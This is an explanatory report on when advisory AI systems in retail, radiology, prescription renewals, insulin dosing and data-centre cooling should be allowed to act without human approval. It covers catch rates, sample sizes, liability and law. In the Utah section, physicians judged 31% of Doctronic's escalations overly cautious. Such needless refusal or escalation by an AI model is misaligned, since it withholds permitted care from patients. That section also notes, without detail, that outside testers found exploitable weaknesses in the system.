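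Managers earned more if revenue rose, but many still priced to clear the stock. Before they had the software, they had usually cut a price when the goods seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. The software sometimes recommended keeping the price and accepting some unsold stock, because that would bring in more revenue. When managers deviated from its advice, they often cut a price it had recommended keeping.

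In 2011, Zara began showing managers an on-screen score from 0 to 100 for their revenue performance, which had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice. In 2012 it added each manager's score for the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own shops. A score of 62 means little by itself, but a manager who can see that it was 70 a year earlier has a reason to ask what changed.

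Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, so there was no randomised comparison. Managers at its own shops had also helped to design the screen, so they are an imperfect comparison group. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the least advice and fell by 4.7 among those who had followed the most. Some of that change would have happened without the new screen, because people at the extremes one year tend to be closer to the average the next. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things changed in those years, and the study didn't test whether the recommendations that managers newly followed were right.

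Still, Zara gave managers feedback on revenue and deliberately left them free to disagree. A target for following advice can force staff to accept recommendations they know are wrong. If 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong and managers require staff to follow 95%, staff can reject at most half of the wrong ones, even if they recognise every error and never reject good advice. Penda's coaching carried a milder version of this risk when it ranked clinicians by their unresolved red alerts. Managers can reduce the risk by basing feedback on a reviewed sample and giving credit for rejecting wrong advice as well as for following right advice.

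### Blame

Fear of a lawsuit may be the strongest incentive in medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

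*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects how jurors assign blame. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged bleeding on a scan but the radiologist saw none, and the patient was given a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already displayed, 106 of 142 jurors (nearly 75%) found a failure in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% interval about 11 to 33).

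The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions, so jurors were responding to how carefully the radiologist seemed to have worked. Even after two readings, more than half of the jurors faulted the radiologist. A written story is much simpler than a trial, which also involves lawyers, expert witnesses and discussion among jurors. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double read would reduce blame when the AI also misses the problem.

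Such verdicts can discourage justified overrides. Suppose a radiologist would reject 1,000 AI flags over several years and would be right about 990 of them. Those 990 patients avoid unnecessary scans, drugs and worry, but they will probably never know it. The other 10 may sue, and the AI's flag will count against the radiologist. Accepting all 1,000 flags is safer for the radiologist, whether or not it is better for patients. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the view of Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, that the penalty for disagreeing with AI is too high and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. If a hospital records a high rate of followed advice, that rate might partly reflect fear of lawsuits.

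Disagreement with an AI also counts against physicians in decisions about treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in 2023 and 2024 to judge a physician whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The physician had either accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give a standard or a non-standard dose. The 1,202 American adults gave these average ratings for how reasonable the decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7:

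| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI added 0.42 points to a physician's rating whichever dose the patient received, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. A physician who rejected standard advice got neither increase. When the advice was non-standard, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. In Germany, where courts appoint physicians as experts, a group of 248 physicians also rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 against 6.03). These effects are modest, and all the average ratings were above the middle of the scale.

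In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, 3 of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation, while 2 thought AI could help by documenting the reasons for a decision. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it.

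A hospital can further protect its staff by keeping the system's error rates available. In the Brown University experiment, when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third among jurors who were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. A hospital that counts its system's errors during the advisory stage will have such figures for its own patients.

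Telling physicians that they are responsible does not seem to make them more accurate. Liu and Wu gave 96 Chinese physicians ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians told that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers scored 49.6%. That drop could be due to chance, but their confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well. A fourth group, who saw prompts about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, scored 71.7%.

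Physicians in the last two groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the control group. But physicians in one of the two groups were right 22 percentage points more often than those in the other, so counting changed decisions would have wrongly made the two designs look equally successful. Each group had only 24 physicians. The prompts may have worked mainly by reminding physicians to look again, and they could lose their effect once physicians had seen them hundreds of times.

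## Deciding whether the system may act alone

Once staff use the advice well, someone will ask whether they still need to approve it, for example when furnace operators have accepted 98% of setpoints for a year. The advisory record can help answer this. If reviewers have checked a sample, the record shows how often the advice was right in ordinary cases. It also shows why staff rejected the advice they didn't follow. If operators keep giving the same reason, such as a sensor that reads low after cleaning, the developers have a fault to fix before anyone discusses autonomy.

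The record provides much weaker evidence about the cases that people took over. Suppose operators follow 900 of 1,000 recommendations and 9 of the 900 turn out badly, which is 1%. If the software had acted alone, the other 100 recommendations would have taken effect too. The error rate over all 1,000 cases would then be between 0.9%, if all 100 were sound, and 10.9%, if all 100 were wrong. Narrowing that range requires information beyond the log, which blinded reviewers can provide.

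Approving each action also stops small errors from adding up. Suppose a fault makes the software raise the furnace temperature by two degrees every hour, and the operator corrects the temperature at the start of each eight-hour shift. The error never exceeds 16 degrees, and no single recommendation looks alarming. Without these corrections, the furnace would be 144 degrees too hot after three days.

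### How many cases are enough

Serious errors may be so rare that none occur during the advisory stage. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a site therefore needs about 30,000 cases without one. If one error occurs, it needs about 47,000 cases in total.

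This assumes that someone would have noticed every error. If reviewers notice only 40%, as at site A, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.4 × *n*):

| Cases with no serious error noticed | Upper limit if reviewers notice every error | Upper limit if they notice 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 | 1 in 167 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 75,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

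At the rate of COMPOSER's alerts in San Diego, about 235 a month, collecting 30,000 cases would take more than ten years. A controller that acts every five minutes would reach 30,000 decisions in 15 weeks, but those weeks might not include a winter, and one faulty sensor could affect thousands of decisions in a row. Decisions made under the same conditions provide far less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The count also has to restart after a substantial change to the model.

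A low rate of harm can also be misleading. At site A, staff caught 40 of 100 wrong recommendations, so harm would rise by about two-thirds without them. Site B has a better safety record because its staff caught 90 of 100, but harm there would rise tenfold without them.

### Enforcing the advice or running a trial

Amazon's planners were right that overrides hide how well an algorithm would have done, but a company can measure this without enforcing every decision the algorithm makes. It doesn't need to enforce any of them if it can see the outcome whether or not staff override the algorithm, as with a sales forecast.

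Suppose software makes 10,000 low-risk recommendations a year and staff override 2,000 of them. Enforcing every recommendation would add evidence only about those 2,000, since the other 8,000 take effect anyway. If the company enforces all 2,000 and 300 turn out badly, it can estimate that 15% of the rejected advice was bad, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. If it instead enforces a random 200 and 30 turn out badly, the estimate is still 15%, with a margin of about 5 points. That is precise enough for most decisions, and the company has 30 bad outcomes instead of 300.

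The trial also leaves 1,800 overrides in place for comparison. If only 5% of those turn out badly, staff were right to intervene. A company that enforced every recommendation could compare its 15% only with the rate from an earlier period, when the season, the staff or the workload may have been different.

Randomising single decisions doesn't test a long run of unreviewed actions. To test one, a plant could randomly assign whole weeks to autonomous or advisory mode, and a clinic could randomly assign all of a patient's renewals to the same mode. The site should decide beforehand which cases count as low-risk, who can stop the trial and what result would end it early.

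Such a trial can be large. If 3% of decisions go wrong whether the system advises or acts alone, the site needs about 4,600 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an error rate more than one percentage point higher under autonomy. Even a trial of that size would reveal little about errors that occur once in 10,000 cases, and nothing about the high-risk cases it excluded.

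### Data-centre cooling at Google

In 2016, Google began giving the operators of its data centres AI recommendations on how to run the cooling equipment. The recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling at several centres directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators suggested this change. They had learned some better practices from the AI, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

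Every five minutes, the software takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It discards settings whose predicted effects are too uncertain and chooses among those that meet safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's control system then checks the choice against a second set of limits before applying it. If the software breaks a limit, or an operator switches it off, the data centre reverts to conventional rules.

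Cooling efficiency was 12% better than before AI control when the autonomous system launched, and around 30% better nine months later. That is still below the 40% from the advisory stage. Google had confined the autonomous system to a narrower range of settings, which would reduce the savings, but the 30% and 40% figures may also cover different sites and conditions. Gamble and Gao don't report the override rate, the standard the system had to meet before it could act alone, or results from comparable data centres without the AI.

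The handover was still easier to defend than most would be. A data centre measures temperature and energy use continuously, so operators soon notice a bad setting and can usually reverse it. A missed tumour may take much longer to discover, because the patient may not return for a year.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, picks out chest X-rays that show no abnormality. In autonomous mode, it signs off the reports on those X-rays itself and sends the other X-rays to a radiologist. Before it received European certification, it ran under supervision for more than a year on over 500,000 X-rays, according to *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*.

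According to the same article, ChestLink is expected to automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. It would act alone only on X-rays it calls normal, so half a million X-rays would include about 75,000 to 200,000 that test this decision. If radiologists had reliably checked all of these and found no serious misses, the upper limit on the rate of such misses would be between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 67,000. Ordinary supervised reporting is a weaker check, because the radiologist may already know that the software found nothing.

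Estimates of how much work hospitals could hand over to AI vary widely. In a 2023 Danish study described in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, the software identified 28% of normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all examinations. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) put the share at about 20% for a different algorithm, which two English hospital trusts were using as decision support. A later review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, found shares from 15.0% to 99.8%, and 54.8% in a sample of more than half a million. Much of this variation depends on how many patients are ill.

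The review also puts the software's average sensitivity at 97.8%. If half of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal, the software would miss 110 of the abnormal ones. The review cites sensitivities of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, who would miss between 225 and 2,320. These figures come from different studies with different patients, so they don't prove the software is safer. But they show why a hospital needs to know its own radiologists' miss rate before it decides how many misses to tolerate from the software.

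Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays. *Transforming radiology workflows*, a case study by the vendor, Oxipit, reports that ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them with 99.9% sensitivity. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year and spends three to four minutes on each, so autonomous reporting could save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year. The hospital's physicians still validate every result, which Oxipit attributes to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act.

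Good accuracy therefore hasn't been enough for the system to be allowed to act alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes similar obstacles in Britain, including radiation and data protection rules and the lack of any framework for who is responsible for an error. Some sites have gone further. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, installed ChestLink for preventive check-ups so that healthy patients could go home soon after the examination, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Because most of these patients are healthy, a normal result is more likely to be right.

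Hospitals can also gather better evidence before they let a system act alone. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at several centres and analyses the software's failures. A silent trial suits this task well because the radiologists' own reports can provide an independent check.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing autonomy in stages. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to process prescription renewals for about 190 drugs. The patient photographs the pill bottle or label, the software checks a national prescription database, and the AI asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

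The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

- Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the pharmacy gets the renewal straight away and physicians review it afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

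The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. Even if there are no serious errors in the first 1,250 patients, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 1 in 417. The monthly sample would then be slow to reveal a problem. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error a month, a 10% sample would include one about every ten months. If reviewers notice 40% of the serious errors they see, they would find one about every two years.

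Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree | Total |
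|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| **Total** | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%. Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two physicians found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. But the second physician saw only cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If another physician had also checked the 655 approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, there would have been about 33 more disagreements.

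Physicians disagree with each other too, so 100% agreement between physicians and the AI isn't a realistic target. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, neither the AI nor the physician would have known, and both would probably have approved an unsafe renewal.

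Utah has taken up some of these concerns. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The state has since tightened its requirements on records, removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation. After about three months, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers had found weaknesses that could be deliberately exploited, and the state did not yet have strong evidence of benefit.

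After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since physicians had found it overcautious. The physicians' reviews of the current version couldn't show that a less cautious version was safe, because the less cautious version would make mistakes that the current one avoids by escalating. The list of drugs is also too broad for a trial of low-risk autonomy. The agreement excludes drugs that people might abuse, but the list includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

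Utah set firmer conditions for its second pilot, in which the company Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. None of Doctronic's three figures would have met the first requirement, if Utah had counted them the same way.

Pass marks help, but small samples make them unreliable. To pass, Legion can have at most four disagreements with physicians in 250 requests. If physicians disagreed with 3% of its decisions in the long run, it would still pass about 13% of the time by luck. The pass marks also count trivial and dangerous disagreements equally, so Utah needs a separate limit for serious errors.

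### Insulin doses from UpDoc

UpDoc advises adults with type 2 diabetes on how much insulin to take, without a clinician approving each dose. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posted the product's clearance in December 2025 and that the company announced it in June 2026.

The insulin system described in Steptoe's *The FDA cleared its first patient-facing LLM* acts alone mostly by applying a fixed algorithm. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text. A language model handles the conversation, but the locked algorithm calculates the dose, so the same readings and settings always produce the same dose. The language model could still cause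 a dosing error if it recorded a glucose reading of 210 when the patient said 120, though the maximum dose would limit the harm.

UpDoc's clearance did not depend on a record of advisory use. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company showed that UpDoc was equivalent to an existing insulin product and supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. This evidence is reasonable support for a known formula with fixed limits, but it would be much weaker for a language model that chose the doses itself, because nobody could list in advance everything the model might recommend.

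### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 doesn't require a person to confirm each result, except for some systems that identify people from biometric data. It therefore doesn't by itself rule out autonomous X-ray reports. Dutch medical law is probably the bigger obstacle at Leiden.

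Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems used in areas such as employment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation planning a handover should confirm which date applies to its system.

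In the United States, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Among other conditions for the exemption, the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. Software doesn't qualify if it analyses medical images or if it directs patients without a clinician. Removing the clinician can therefore turn an exempt tool into a device that needs FDA clearance. State law may also prevent the software from acting alone. Utah waived its own requirements for Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

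The European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work with a person as a team and may carry out some decisions under supervision, and level 3 systems act much more independently. Advisory mode falls under level 1, so a supplier who wants the same software to act on its advice has to justify a higher level.

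None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. An organisation can comply by giving someone a stop button and good information without knowing whether that person would notice a mistake.

### Whether clinician review is worth keeping

In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon argues that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on as a failsafe. In his example, a specialist believes a thyroid nodule flagged by an AI is a harmless cyst, but faces extra paperwork and legal risk for rejecting the result.

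Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* that companies which simply add a clinician as a final checkpoint risk creating "liability sinks", people who absorb the blame for decisions made by others. They based their recommendations on simulated consultations with British clinicians. Participants agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

The low catch rates among clinicians in Kenya and radiologists reading mammograms support this criticism. So does an analysis of 52 studies, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, in which fewer than half of the clinician-AI combinations did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

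Physicians' organisations want physicians to keep reviewing the system's decisions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state refused to suspend the pilot, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviews every decision. That is a fair defence of the first phase, but it can't justify the third, when physicians will review only a sample of decisions.

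Whether a weak check is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At site A, staff caught 40 wrong recommendations but overrode 270 right ones, so their review did more good than harm only if following a wrong recommendation does more than 6.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (270 ÷ 40). A missed overdose could easily be that much worse than a delayed painkiller, but using a cardboard box one size too large wouldn't be that much worse than rejecting the right box. Site B's staff caught 90 errors and overrode 220 right recommendations, so their review did more good than harm if the ratio was above about 2.4, not counting the time it took.

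The criticism is a persuasive argument against treating a clinician's approval as proof of safety. It doesn't justify removing the clinician, because a poorly checked system may be even more dangerous without any check. A hospital should keep clinician review for serious decisions, measure how many deliberately inserted errors the reviewers catch, and give reviewers enough time to do the checks. It should also add limits that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as UpDoc's maximum dose or the second set of checks at Google's data centres.

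### Choosing what to do next

The organisation should set its limits before it sees the results, including the highest rate of serious errors it will accept. It should also decide separately for each type of case. A plant might let software adjust fuel flow to change the temperature by up to two degrees, keep larger changes advisory, and turn the advice off during start-up.

| Decision | When the evidence supports it | What to do next |
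|---|---|---|
| **Extend advice** | Reviewed advice is mostly right and improves results, but there are too few cases to rule out serious errors, or people still catch important mistakes. | Keep people in charge. Set the number of cases and the date for the next decision. |
| **Fix it** | Errors or justified overrides have a common cause, such as missing data or bad timing, or staff miss too many inserted errors. | Correct the cause. If the model changes, run it silently again and restart the count. |
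| **Grant limited autonomy** | In a defined group of low-risk, reversible cases, a randomised trial finds results about as good as with review. The upper limit for serious errors is acceptable, and the law allows it. | Let the system act only on those cases. Keep automatic limits, a way to stop it, random checks and regular unaided practice for staff. |
| **Withdraw** | Results are worse than without the system and repairs have failed, serious errors exceed the limit, or nobody can find out whether the advice is right. | Switch it off, return to the previous method and check past cases for harm. |
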